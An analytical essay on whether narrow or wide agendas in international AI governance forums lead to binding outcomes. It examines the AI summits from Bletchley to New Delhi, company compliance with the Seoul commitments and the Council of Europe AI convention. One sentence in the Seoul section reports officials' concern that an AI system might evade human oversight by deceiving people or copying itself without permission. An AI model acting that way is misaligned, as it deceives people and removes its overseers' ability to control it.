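# Issue scope and binding outcomes in international AI governance forums

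## What issue scope and binding force mean, and why they might be related

Governments discuss the international governance of artificial intelligence (AI) at a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023, in United Nations bodies, in regional organisations such as the Council of Europe, and in arms control talks. Some of these forums address a single topic, such as weapons that select their own targets. Others deal with safety, jobs, human rights and access to computing power all at once. A few forums produce treaties, which create obligations under international law, but most produce declarations or pledges, which do not.

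Short agendas have not consistently led to binding agreements, though one might expect them to make such agreements easier to reach. The 2023 summit at Bletchley Park concentrated on one topic, the safety of the most capable AI systems, while its 2026 successor in New Delhi had seven themes, and both ended in voluntary texts. Some older negotiations with far longer agendas produced the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea and the agreements of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which each cover dozens of topics and bind the states that joined them.

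### What issue scope measures

Issue scope is the number and range of topics that a forum's mandate or outcome text covers. *The Rational Design of International Institutions* (Koremenos, Lipson and Snidal, 2001) describes it as a continuum. The 1965 US–Canada auto trade deal is near one end because it dealt with one or two narrow matters, while the Antarctic Treaty System, which covers a mix of scientific, economic and political issues, is near the other.

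Placing a real agreement on that line is difficult because issues have no clear boundaries. Trade in goods might count as one topic, or as two if farm products are separated from manufactures. Koremenos and colleagues give greenhouse gas emissions as an example of a narrow agenda, yet an agreement that limits emissions affects power stations, transport, farming and foreign aid. Similarly, "AI safety" could be one topic or several, depending on whether cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control count separately. Koremenos and colleagues suggest looking for changes. When negotiators add a matter that they could clearly have handled elsewhere, scope has grown, whatever the count was before.

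Even a careful count of topics can overstate how much a text requires and whom it covers. A declaration may name ten topics but ask governments to act on only one of them. A text may also cover many topics but exempt the actors who matter most. For example, a treaty on AI and human rights that left out armed forces, intelligence agencies and private companies could list many subjects but would apply to few of the AI systems that worry its supporters.

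States also cannot always choose the scope of a negotiation freely. In the law of the sea negotiations, according to Koremenos and colleagues, states could not separate jurisdiction over ocean territory from fishing rights and the coastal environment. Other ocean topics had little in common, and states combined them mainly because they had framed the subject as the "common heritage of mankind".

### Legal force, precision, delegation and depth

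A text is binding if it creates obligations under international law for the states that consent to it. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, is now working on a definition of non-binding agreements. *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements* (Fife, 2026), a statement by the chair of the Commission's drafting committee, presents the committee's proposal to define one as a written agreement between states or international organisations that, as such, "does not create any rights or obligations" or other binding effects under international law. The words "as such" leave room for indirect effects. Fife mentions that a non-binding agreement might help to show how states interpret a treaty and could bind a participant under its own domestic law.

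People often use "binding" loosely, to mean that an agreement is strict, detailed or enforceable. Those are separate properties. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, split the legal character of an agreement into three parts:

- Obligation, meaning that a rule legally binds states and exposes their conduct to scrutiny under international law.
- Precision, meaning that the rule defines without ambiguity what it requires, permits or forbids.
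- Delegation, meaning that states have given a third party, such as a court or an agency, the authority to interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes, and possibly to make further rules.

Obligation, precision and delegation can each vary without the others. The 1963 treaty against nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water is binding and quite precise, but delegates almost no authority. The Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War agreement on security and cooperation in Europe, is moderately precise and explicitly non-binding. The WTO's agreement on intellectual property scores high on all three.

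Depth is a separate property, and Abbott and colleagues deliberately exclude the content of rules from their definition. An agreement is deep to the extent that it requires its members to do what they would not have done anyway. A treaty can be binding but shallow, and Raustiala (2005), in *Form and Substance in International Agreements*, cites the arms reduction treaty that the United States and Russia signed in 2002. The White House described it as codifying cuts that the two presidents had already announced. The treaty required little beyond those cuts, although it did make the promises harder for a later president to drop. By contrast, the committee of supervisors behind the Basel Accord on bank capital says that its conclusions have no legal force, but countries implement the accord anyway.

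Depth also varies among members. Raustiala points out that powerful states can usually shape commitments to their liking, so an average tends to hide deeper demands on weaker states and shallower ones on stronger states. The states facing the deepest demands are also the least likely to join. A handful of countries host the leading AI developers, so an agreement with a hundred members could be deep for ninety-five of them and still change very little.

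Scholars disagree about whether legal force comes in degrees. Abbott and colleagues treat obligation as a continuum, with many "soft" forms between law and its absence. Raustiala treats it as binary, and divides agreements into binding contracts and nonbinding pledges. On this view, a vague treaty clause is still law, as is a constitutional rule that no court will enforce. The binary reading is more useful for comparing forums, because anyone can check whether a state has ratified a treaty, and because weak wording is then counted under precision and depth rather than legal force.

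### How a text becomes law

A treaty goes through several steps before it binds anyone. Negotiators first adopt the text, for instance by voting on it or initialling it, according to the list of treaty terms from DIRCO, South Africa's foreign ministry. States then sign it. If the treaty calls for ratification, a signature is not yet consent to be bound, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency's *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. It shows that the state is willing to continue the treaty-making process, and it obliges the state to refrain in good faith from acts that would defeat the treaty's purpose.

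A state consents to be bound by a treaty when it ratifies it, a formal act that in many countries requires a vote in parliament. The World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO) notes that acceptance and approval have the same legal effect, as does accession, by which a state joins a treaty that others have already negotiated and signed. The treaty binds the states that have consented from the date it enters into force. The Samoa Ombudsman's *NHRI Infosheet 22 Key definitions* (2022) says that this usually requires a fixed number of states to have ratified or acceded.

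Suppose forty states sign a treaty that needs ten ratifications to take effect. If eight ratify, it binds nobody. If twelve ratify, it binds only those twelve. A news report of a "binding treaty with forty signatories" could describe either case.

A voluntary text has no such second stage, so the process ends once the participants adopt or endorse it. Negotiators often choose the title "declaration" to signal that they intend no obligations. The Samoa Ombudsman adds, however, that the provisions of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which was non-binding when adopted in 1948, have since gained force as customary law. Any judgement about a forum's legal output therefore holds only as of a certain date.

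### How linked topics can rescue or sink a deal

Older agreements include every combination of narrow or wide scope and binding or non-binding force. The 1963 test ban was narrow and binding, and the WTO agreements are wide and binding. The Forest Principles and Agenda 21, both from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio, were non-binding, the first covering one topic and the second many. Any relation between scope and legal force can therefore only be a tendency, and there are good arguments for either direction.

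The argument for wide agendas rests on issue linkage, which means combining topics in one bargain so that a gain on one offsets a loss on another. Suppose two states, A and B, decide by unanimity. Each values having no agreement at zero and vetoes any proposal that would leave it worse off than that. The proposal is a package deal, which the states must accept or refuse as a whole.

| Proposal | Payoff to A | Payoff to B | Result |
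|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 alone | 5 | −2 | B vetoes |
| Topic 2 alone | −3 | 4 | A vetoes |
| Topics 1 and 2 | 2 | 2 | Both accept |
| Topics 1, 2 and 3 | 3 | −2 | B vetoes |

Two forums that each covered one topic would produce no deal, because B would lose on topic 1 and A would lose on topic 2. A single forum covering both topics would produce one, because A gains more on topic 1 than it loses on topic 2, and B gains more on topic 2 than it loses on topic 1.

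Topic 3 is worth 1 to A and −4 to B. Adding it cuts the joint gain from 4 to 1 and leaves B worse off than with no agreement. A still has a motive to press for it, because A would get 3 instead of 2 if B gave way. Koremenos and colleagues count this kind of hold-up among the drawbacks of a wide agenda. A could also offer B aid or technology in return for its consent. A transfer worth 2.5 would leave each state with 0.5, which is better than no agreement but much worse than the 2 each would get from the deal on two topics.

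Vague wording is often the easiest way to reach agreement. If the negotiators water down topic 3 to a quarter of its original effect, it is worth 0.25 to A and −1 to B. The whole package is then worth 2.25 to A and 1 to B, so it passes. The agreement's scope has widened to three topics, but its depth on topic 3 has fallen because it demands little there.

Larger groups make the veto problem worse. If each of 100 states independently has a 99% chance of finding a package acceptable, the chance that none objects is about 37%. If one more topic lowers each state's figure to 98%, the chance falls to about 13%. Real governments bargain in blocs and trade favours, so their decisions are not independent and these numbers overstate the difficulty. But they show why adding a topic that few states object to can still make unanimous agreement much less likely.

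To add legal force to the example, suppose that the state that loses on each topic is the one that has to act. In a voluntary deal on topics 1 and 2, B can take its gain on topic 2 and quietly neglect topic 1, while A does the opposite. If both do so, neither gains from the trade. States that rely on linkage therefore have a reason to want binding obligations, or some other assurance that the other side will act. Topic 3 reverses the incentive, because B would veto a binding text that included it but might sign a voluntary one and then do nothing about it. A wide agenda should therefore favour binding law when gains on some topics offset losses on others, and voluntary texts when the added topics provide no such offset.

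### What the Rational Design conjectures explain

Koremenos and colleagues offer three conjectures about when states will choose a wider scope. Scope should increase with the number and variety of actors, because states with different priorities have more to trade. For example, rich countries that care about the environment often link it to development and technology when they need poorer countries to take part. Scope should also increase when a problem has severe distributional effects, benefiting a few states and harming others, because including another topic can compensate the losers. Finally, scope should increase when states are strongly tempted to cheat, because linking issues gives the others a way to retaliate. The United States may decide not to tax European wine, for example, if it expects Europe to retaliate against American beef.

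Despite these advantages, states do not link every issue to every other. Koremenos and colleagues argue that each added topic makes bargaining harder, creates chances for hold-up, and brings a risk of unravelling, in which failure on one issue brings down the rest. On this reasoning, states should keep adding topics until the drawbacks of one more roughly equal its benefits. These claims are conjectures. Each isolates one cause and rests on the assumption that states design institutions purposefully. Other scholars have since tested them on treaty data.

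The three conjectures concern scope, which is one of five features of institutions that the framework is meant to explain. The others are membership, centralisation of tasks, control over decisions, and flexibility. Whether an agreement is binding is not one of the five. The framework covers any explicit arrangement that international actors negotiate, including treaties and informal clubs such as the G7, so a forum can fit all three conjectures without producing any law.

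Koremenos and colleagues address legal force indirectly, mentioning non-binding "soft" law as one way to keep an arrangement flexible. They expect severe distributional conflict to increase both scope and flexibility, which would tend to produce forums with wide scope and non-binding outcomes. They also expect a larger number of actors to widen scope but reduce flexibility, because renegotiation is hard in big groups, and this would tend to produce wide forums with binding outcomes. Their framework therefore allows either a positive or a negative correlation between scope and binding force, depending on which pressure dominates. This inference is loose because flexibility also includes escape clauses and expiry dates in binding treaties.

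### Two other ways to read a correlation

If most wide forums turned out to end in voluntary texts, the long agenda could be a result of the voluntary status rather than its cause. Governments may first settle that nothing will bind them and then let the agenda grow, because an extra paragraph in a declaration commits them to very little. In the example above, B has no strong reason to keep topic 3 out of a text that it is free to ignore. Cutting topics from such a forum would not make a treaty more likely.

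The order of events helps distinguish these readings. Koremenos and colleagues warn that separating cause from effect in institutional design requires looking at the sequence of changes and the reasons for them. If the organisers of a forum ruled out a treaty before the new topics arrived, their arrival did not cause that choice. This test is imperfect, because organisers who expect a sprawling agenda may rule out a treaty for that reason.

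A third factor may also drive both scope and legal force, and the decision rule is a strong candidate. Under a consensus rule, a forum adopts a text only if no participating state objects. Each state can withhold its agreement until the text includes its favourite topic, which widens the agenda, and can block any obligation it dislikes, which pushes the text towards voluntary language. *Collective Decision Making in International Governance* describes a risk of paralysis in collective decisions and names soft law and decisions without consensus as two devices that moderate it. A forum that insists on consensus has ruled out the second device, so it has more reason to use soft law. If the decision rule, rather than scope, limits legal force, a consensus forum with a single topic should also struggle to produce law.

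The position of the leading powers may also explain whether outcomes are binding. Abbott and colleagues observe that states often turn to softer arrangements where norms are contested and concern for sovereignty is strong. A government that regards AI as vital to its economy and military may refuse binding limits however many topics are on the agenda.

### Five points of comparison

Choosing between these explanations takes the same five facts about each forum:

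1. Topics covered, in the mandate and in the final text, and whether the list grew over time.
2. Who and what is exempt, such as armed forces, intelligence agencies or private companies.
3. The decision rule: consensus, a vote, or a text open to whichever states wish to sign.
4. The position of the leading powers, which for AI means above all the United States and China, and whether they took part, signed and ratified.
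5. Legal force and depth: whether the outcome is binding, on which states and since when, and how far it requires them to change what they do.

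## The AI summits from Bletchley to New Delhi: a widening agenda and voluntary texts throughout

Governments have held four AI summits since 2023, at Bletchley Park in Britain and in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The agenda kept growing and the number of endorsers roughly tripled, but every outcome text was voluntary and no summit opened treaty negotiations.

The table compares the text that drew the most governments at each summit.

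| Summit | Main topics | Endorsers | Leading powers missing | Most specific promise by governments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Safety of advanced AI | 28 countries and the EU | None | Support a research network and meet again in 2024 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation, inclusivity | 27 countries and the EU | China | Work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit |
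| Paris, February 2025 | Five tracks, including the future of work | About 60 | US and UK | A call for an observatory on AI's energy use |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Seven pillars, including skills, science and access to computing | 88 | None | Voluntary platforms for sharing AI tools and examples of their use |

The totals for Paris and New Delhi include international organisations as well as countries. Reported totals for New Delhi range from 88 to 91, and the table uses the count from 21 February 2026, when India released the declaration.

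### Bletchley and Seoul

The Bletchley summit's declaration mentions much more than safety, despite the summit's reputation for covering a single topic. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, lists human rights, fairness, bias, privacy and the digital divide among the matters that need attention. The participants welcomed other forums' work on these issues and limited their own agenda to the risks of advanced AI, which the Bletchley and Seoul texts call "frontier AI". They were most concerned about risks in cybersecurity and biotechnology.

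The countries' promises about advanced AI were vague. They agreed to identify risks of shared concern, build up evidence about them, and each develop their own risk-based policies, "collaborating as appropriate" and accepting that national approaches may differ. Only the promise to meet again in 2024 had a date, and a government could have kept most of the others without changing what it was already doing.

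On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries, the EU and leading AI companies discussed an even narrower topic, the safety testing of new models. China, which had endorsed the main declaration, was not among them. The UK government published the outcome as *Safety Testing* (2023), a chair's statement of what the participants had "recognised". If a short agenda and a small group of friendly governments were enough to produce binding law, this meeting had the best chance of any in the series, but it produced a less formal text than the previous day's declaration.

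South Korea and Britain co-hosted the Seoul summit, which added innovation and inclusivity to the agenda, as the Washington think tank CSIS notes in *The AI Seoul Summit*. Leaders of ten countries and the EU agreed a short text, which the Australian government reproduces as *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Ministers from a larger group then agreed a longer one, the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), which covers low-power chips, copyright, access to AI for small firms, and training for workers in developing countries.

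The ministers' section on safety was nevertheless more precise than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. It described the severe risks that an AI system might meaningfully help non-state actors make or use chemical or biological weapons, or might evade human oversight, for instance by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks would become severe without safeguards, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before the Paris summit. The UK government's press release, *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, described this as an agreement to develop shared risk thresholds. The ministers had committed to much less, and the Paris statement contained no thresholds.

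Neither the Bletchley Declaration nor the Seoul ministers' statement mentions governments' own military uses of AI. The Seoul statement covers weapons risks only from non-state actors, so a state that used AI in its own weapons programmes would not violate it, although it might break the existing treaties that the ministers cited.

The UK government's press release says China took part in the Seoul discussions in person but does not list it as a signatory. Brazil and Ireland, which had endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, are also missing from the list, while Mexico and New Zealand are new. The summits do not use a strict consensus rule, so a government that dislikes a text can decline to sign it without blocking it for the others. Hosts want many signatories, which gives them a reason to soften the wording, but no state had a formal veto that could explain why the outcomes were voluntary.

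### Paris and New Delhi

France organised its summit around public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India, endorsed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined.

Britain and the United States declined to sign the Paris statement for different reasons. The British government said that the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not sufficiently address harder questions about national security. In effect, it found the text too weak on the topics that had dominated Bletchley. US Vice President JD Vance warned in his Paris speech against excessive regulation and said that worrying about safety would not win the future of AI. A stronger text on the governance of advanced AI might have won Britain's support, but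 would probably have made it harder for the United States to sign.

A year later, the New Delhi Declaration widened the agenda further. Its seven pillars covered access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and resilient and efficient systems. Both the United States and China endorsed it. Michael Kratsios, the White House technology adviser who led the US delegation, told the summit that his government totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could take this position and still endorse the declaration because its initiatives were voluntary. State B was in the same position on topic 3 in the earlier bargaining example.

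The shared endorsement did not bring the United States and China much closer. By July 2026, Brookings had published a briefing titled *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

The most precise text of the whole series came from companies. At Seoul sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, agreed to a document that the policy archive AGORA reproduces as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework, meaning a policy on how it would manage severe risks from its models, before the Paris summit in February 2025. The framework had to include:

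- thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated, with an explanation of how the company chose them;
- the safeguards that would keep risks below those thresholds;
- the process the company would follow if a model reached a threshold. If safeguards could not bring the risk back down, the company would not develop or deploy the model at all.

Outsiders could check these promises better than anything the governments had agreed, because the promises came with a deadline, a required document and a list of its contents. But each company set its own thresholds and could withhold commercially sensitive information, and no government or agency had the authority to decide whether a company had complied. In the terms of Abbott and colleagues, the commitments were fairly precise but involved no legal obligation and no delegation.

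Within days of the deadline, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, published a tracker that graded the sixteen companies on what they had made public. Ten had not fulfilled every component, including Meta, xAI and Mistral AI. Six received an F, and the best grade was a B-, for Anthropic. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, summarises a tracker of the commitments slightly differently, with six companies fully compliant, four partly compliant and six falling short.

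"Fully compliant" is a generous description of those six. The Midas Project found vague risk thresholds at all the companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft. Under the commitments, it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, and a vague threshold does not allow that. The count of who published what is more reliable than the letter grades, which are one organisation's judgement of quality.

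More companies published frameworks after the deadline. Four had joined the original sixteen signatories by then, and the news service MLex (2025) reported that they included more Chinese companies. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in its December review, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, names six signatories without one: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM has only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung has published a framework for AI that runs on devices. Ten of the original sixteen had therefore published the kind of framework METR was looking for. None of the three Chinese signatories had.

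Not all of the published frameworks contain what the companies promised. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve published frameworks, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Only six of the twenty signatories had all three: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft. This count may be slightly too strict, because the Seoul text allowed companies to define thresholds by something other than capabilities, such as estimates of risk.

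*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) is a more demanding review, scoring the same twelve companies on 65 weighted criteria that draw on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could have avoided much of the shortfall by using known methods.

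These percentages describe companies' documents, not their conduct, and they do not measure compliance with the Seoul commitments, which asked for less than the 65 criteria. But Stelling and colleagues identified weaknesses that affect whether such promises can hold. Most frameworks use phrases like "may consider" for important steps such as pausing development. Several measure a model's risk relative to what competitors have already released, so standards could fall across the industry without any company breaking its own rules. Some companies weakened their commitments in later revisions without a clear justification, although the Seoul text had asked them to explain changes publicly.

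The commitments' effect on company behavior is harder to establish. Several companies had begun publishing such policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul, according to METR, so the central promise required little change from them. It required more from companies with no policy, and several of these did publish one. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) met the same difficulty in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, which examines earlier pledges made to the US government from July 2023. They broke the eight pledges into 30 yes-or-no indicators and searched for public evidence on each. The average score across 16 companies was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Eleven companies scored zero on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model. A company may score zero only because it disclosed nothing, and a high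 score may reflect things the company would have done anyway. Wang and colleagues recommend that future pledges be specific and that companies report what they changed as a result.

The Seoul commitments also had an effect outside the summits. Velasco, Martinet and colleagues credit the summits' commitments with giving the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI something to build on. Developers can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and signatories must supply safety frameworks to the EU's AI Office. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for violating their own, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A narrow and fairly precise voluntary text thus helped prepare for binding rules. However, those rules are regional and domestic law, and they do not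 apply to a company just because it signed in Seoul.

### The G7's Hiroshima code

The G7, a smaller forum of seven rich democracies in which the EU also takes part, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. In October of that year, it published a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. The code lists eleven actions, including testing models before release, reporting their limitations and securing them against theft. Like the Seoul commitments, it is voluntary and concerns a limited set of developers. Wang and colleagues cite both as examples of governments' reliance on voluntary measures.

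Since February 2025, companies have been able to report on their use of the code through a standard questionnaire run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Because companies answer the same questions, their reports are easier to compare than the frameworks each company designed for itself after Seoul. But the code does not call for developers to name a level of risk at which they would stop. Reporting remained voluntary after a 2026 update, and a company that reports nothing faces no penalty.

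The G7 chose a voluntary code even though its members are allies with similar political systems and the code has one main subject. Its members also chose voluntary texts for other AI topics, including a 2026 declaration on child safety. This weakens the idea that a long agenda or a large, divided membership keeps AI forums from making law.

### The Oxford proposal to protect a narrow core

*The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) makes the most detailed argument for limiting the summits' scope, in a memo for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative that came out shortly before the Paris summit. Its main co-authors include Duncan Snidal, who also co-wrote *The Rational Design of International Institutions*, and Henry de Zoete, who led the British government's work on the Bletchley summit. The memo's favourable view of the early summits therefore comes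 partly from someone who helped organise them.

Velasco and colleagues considered three options for the scope of the series:

1. The governance of advanced AI alone, as at Bletchley. This would concentrate effort on the most serious risks, but might seem too negative and leave out the benefits.
2. The governance of advanced AI plus its opportunities, such as faster scientific discovery and fairer access. They saw a precedent for this in Seoul.
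3. The governance of advanced AI plus other AI topics, as France was planning. This would bring in more countries and subjects, but also a much larger group of technology companies and disputes over matters like social media.

The memo proposed two tracks to keep advanced AI at the core of the summits. Track 1 would deal with the governance of advanced AI. Its members would be countries chosen by criteria such as AI capabilities or jurisdiction over leading developers, and the major AI companies would also take part. The memo lists the EU and fifteen countries, including the United States, China, India and the United Arab Emirates, as possible members. A committee of these members would set the agenda over several years, so that it did not change with each host. Track 2 would be open to many more countries and would discuss how AI can serve the public interest, on an agenda set by the host.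 Political declarations would mostly be kept for Track 1.

The memo's model of a well-defined scope is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on substances that damage the ozone layer. Velasco and colleagues expect a narrow core to produce more concrete outcomes, which can be voluntary, but they do not argue that a narrower summit would lead to a treaty. They describe the series as a place for dialogue and consensus-building that has no authority to make decisions but might help develop norms and standards.

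In July 2026, after the Paris and New Delhi summits, Velasco, Schuler and colleagues (2026) reassessed the series in *The Future of the AI Summit Series*. They acknowledged that the summits had grown in scale and participation and had hosts lined up through 2028. But the series still had informal governance, host-driven agendas and an ad hoc secretariat, which they argued limited its long-term effect on policy. They renewed the case for two tracks and put more weight on institutions, calling for a durable secretariat, coordinated agendas and separate technical meetings. On this diagnosis, cutting topics would not be enough, because nobody is responsible for following up on earlier summits' promises.

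### The case against a safety-only agenda

In October 2023 more than a hundred trade unions, campaign groups and individuals wrote to the British prime minister that the Bletchley summit had marginalised the communities and workers most affected by AI. They were concerned about harms that had already begun, such as unfair decisions about hiring, credit or policing. A summit on future catastrophic risks offered little to people already harmed in these ways. The research institute IFOW, which studies AI's effects on work, later observed in *Reflections on the Seoul AI Summit* that civil society had minimal representation at Seoul too.

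Most countries also have no company that develops advanced AI. In a forum that deals only with advanced AI, these countries have little to contribute except their endorsement, while a few governments and firms make the decisions. Velasco and colleagues recognised that people might see a selective group as a club of rich countries deciding for everyone else. A safety-only forum also leaves no room for issue linkage, in which poorer countries might accept safety rules in return for computing power or training.

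The record supports the critics on participation. Endorsements rose from 28 countries at Bletchley to about 60 in Paris and 88 in New Delhi, and the later texts devoted much more space to work, skills and access to AI. But part of the increase occurred because Britain had invited only a limited group to Bletchley. The shorter list does not mean that other countries had rejected a safety agenda, and a host could invite ninety countries to discuss a single topic.

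There is much weaker evidence that the wider agenda helped people already affected by AI. No government at the Paris or New Delhi summits took on an enforceable duty towards workers or victims of discrimination. Governments did not exchange safety rules for technology either. The New Delhi declaration covered both secure AI and access to resources, but made neither conditional on the other.

The summits also partly support the Oxford case. A narrow focus may make precise promises possible, but it did not make governments keep them. The most precise promises in the series concerned the safety of advanced AI, and they came from a small group of companies whose text was separate from the broader ministerial statement. This resembles the two-track design, in which a text can stay narrow even when the summit's agenda is wide. But the governments' Bletchley text was about as narrow and contained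 almost nothing that anyone could check. In Seoul, the companies' promise had a deadline and a watchdog, but the governments' own plan for thresholds had produced nothing by the Paris summit.

### Scope, hosts and the US government

The series cannot show whether widening an agenda makes binding law less likely, because all four summits ended in voluntary texts, including the first, which had the narrowest agenda. If Bletchley had produced a treaty and later summits had not, the added topics would be a possible cause. But governments chose a voluntary form before most of the topics were added, which fits the view that agendas grow because a declaration is easy to extend.

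Precision and participation did vary, so the summits provide a little evidence about those. But the host changed each time, and Velasco and colleagues note that each summit's main focus largely followed its host's national priorities. A shift from safety to work or access to computing may therefore reflect French or Indian priorities rather than a general tendency of forums to widen their agendas. The US government also changed when Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden three weeks before the Paris summit.

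Comparing consecutive summits helps separate these causes. Between Bletchley and Seoul, the agenda grew from one main priority to three, while the Biden administration remained in office and Britain stayed on as co-host. The United States endorsed both texts, and the second was more precise. Between Seoul and Paris, the scope, the host and the US government all changed within nine months, so the American refusal in Paris cannot be attributed to the longer agenda. Between Paris and New Delhi, the Trump administration stayed in office and the agenda grew again, yet the United States endorsed the New Delhi text after refusing the Paris one. This suggests that the number of topics was not its main objection.

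China's decisions on whether to sign do not follow the breadth of the agenda either. It endorsed the narrow Bletchley text, did not join the somewhat wider Seoul ministerial statement, and endorsed the wide texts of Paris and New Delhi. The wording of each declaration, relations with the host and a government's general attitude to regulation explain who signed more plausibly than the length of the agenda does. Four summits are too few to show how much each of these mattered.

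### What is settled about Geneva

Switzerland will host the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at the Palexpo centre in Geneva. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the theme is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and the two priorities are to use AI for prosperity and progress and to ensure that its use is trustworthy, responsible and safe. The government has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who directed the physics laboratory CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate for the summit.

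Switzerland has set two priorities, compared with New Delhi's seven pillars, but they are so broad that almost any AI topic could fit under one of them. The Swiss government says it has deliberately left the framework open to new developments. Its August 2026 announcement contains no plan for a treaty and no separate track for advanced AI.

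## The Council of Europe AI convention: many topics in a binding treaty

On 5 September 2024, less than four months after the Seoul summit, nine states and the EU signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI. The signatories included the United States and the United Kingdom, which both declined to endorse the Paris summit's voluntary statement five months later. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 countries and is separate from the EU. The treaty covers AI's effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It is a framework convention, which sets general duties and leaves the detail to later agreements or national law.

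Governments chose a binding form for the convention even though it covers many topics, including privacy, discrimination, elections, the courts, transparency and the testing of AI systems. But they kept most of the duties general and exempted much of what companies, armed forces and intelligence agencies do with AI. The convention has also not entered into force, so it does not yet bind any government.

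### A mandate to write a treaty

The Council of Europe decided on a treaty before the negotiations began. It set up a committee in 2019 to study whether a legal framework for AI was feasible, and in its December 2020 study the committee argued for a binding framework convention. Stoyanova (2025), in *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, reports that the committee preferred this form to a more detailed treaty because detailed duties might be premature, states would be more willing to bind themselves to general ones, and rigid rules might obstruct innovation.

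A second committee began work in 2022, with instructions to draft a binding text "of a transversal character", meaning one that cuts across sectors. Governments therefore chose a binding form and a wide agenda together, so the order of events gives no evidence that the long list of topics made them more or less likely to choose a binding treaty.

The Council of Europe also had established procedures and permanent staff for making treaties. The AI convention is number 225 in its treaty series, which includes the European Convention on Human Rights and widely used treaties on cybercrime and data protection. In 2026, eight countries and the EU signed another new treaty, on the recovery of criminal assets (Council of Europe, 2026). The AI summits had no comparable procedures or permanent staff. The Council's procedures and staff made a treaty easier to produce, but its members still had to choose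 one over a non-binding text, such as the recommendation it issued in 2020 on how algorithms affect human rights.

All 46 member states took part in the negotiations, along with the EU and eleven other states: the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Argentina, Uruguay, Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See. China, India and Russia did not take part. Only member states could vote, but *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), based partly on interviews with people involved, found that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks. The United States had influence without a vote because other governments wanted its signature.

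Hoxtell describes the central tension as between depth and breadth, where breadth means the number of countries that might join, not the number of topics. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU members preferred a treaty that many countries would sign over a more demanding one that few would. The EU was already preparing its own AI Act, so a weaker treaty would not lower standards within the EU.

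Stoyanova traces what the negotiators gave up across the published drafts. The first draft, from June 2022, applied to both public and private actors. It gave people specific rights, including access to records and human review of decisions, and provided for bans on AI systems that posed unacceptable risks. The negotiators removed the risk levels in the next draft, and the direct coverage of companies and nearly all the specific rights in July 2023.

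Most of these subjects remain in the final text in weaker form. For example, a person's right to know when they are dealing with an AI system became a duty on states to "seek to ensure" that people are notified. The drafting sessions were confidential, so the reasons for many of the cuts are unknown. But the sharpest disputes Hoxtell's interviewees remembered were much more about whom the treaty would cover than about which topics it should include.

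### What the articles require

The convention applies to AI systems from design to retirement. Each party must protect human rights and democratic processes and put seven principles into effect: human dignity and autonomy, transparency and oversight, accountability, equality, privacy, reliability, and safe innovation. The treaty also covers remedies and risk management. It leaves much to national law (Council of Europe, 2024).

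| Article | Subject | Operative words | What each state decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Human rights | "shall adopt or maintain measures to ensure" | Whether its existing law is enough |
| 5 | Democratic institutions | "measures that seek to ensure" | Which measures to try |
| 12 | Reliability | "shall take, as appropriate, measures to promote" | When measures are appropriate |
| 13 | Supervised testing environments | "is called upon to enable, as appropriate" | Whether to create them at all |
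| 14 | Remedies | "to the extent remedies are required by its international obligations" | How its existing obligations apply to AI |
| 15 | Telling people that they are dealing with AI | "shall seek to ensure that, as appropriate for the context" | Which situations call for a notice |
| 16 | Bans and moratoria | "shall assess the need for" | Which uses, if any, to prohibit |

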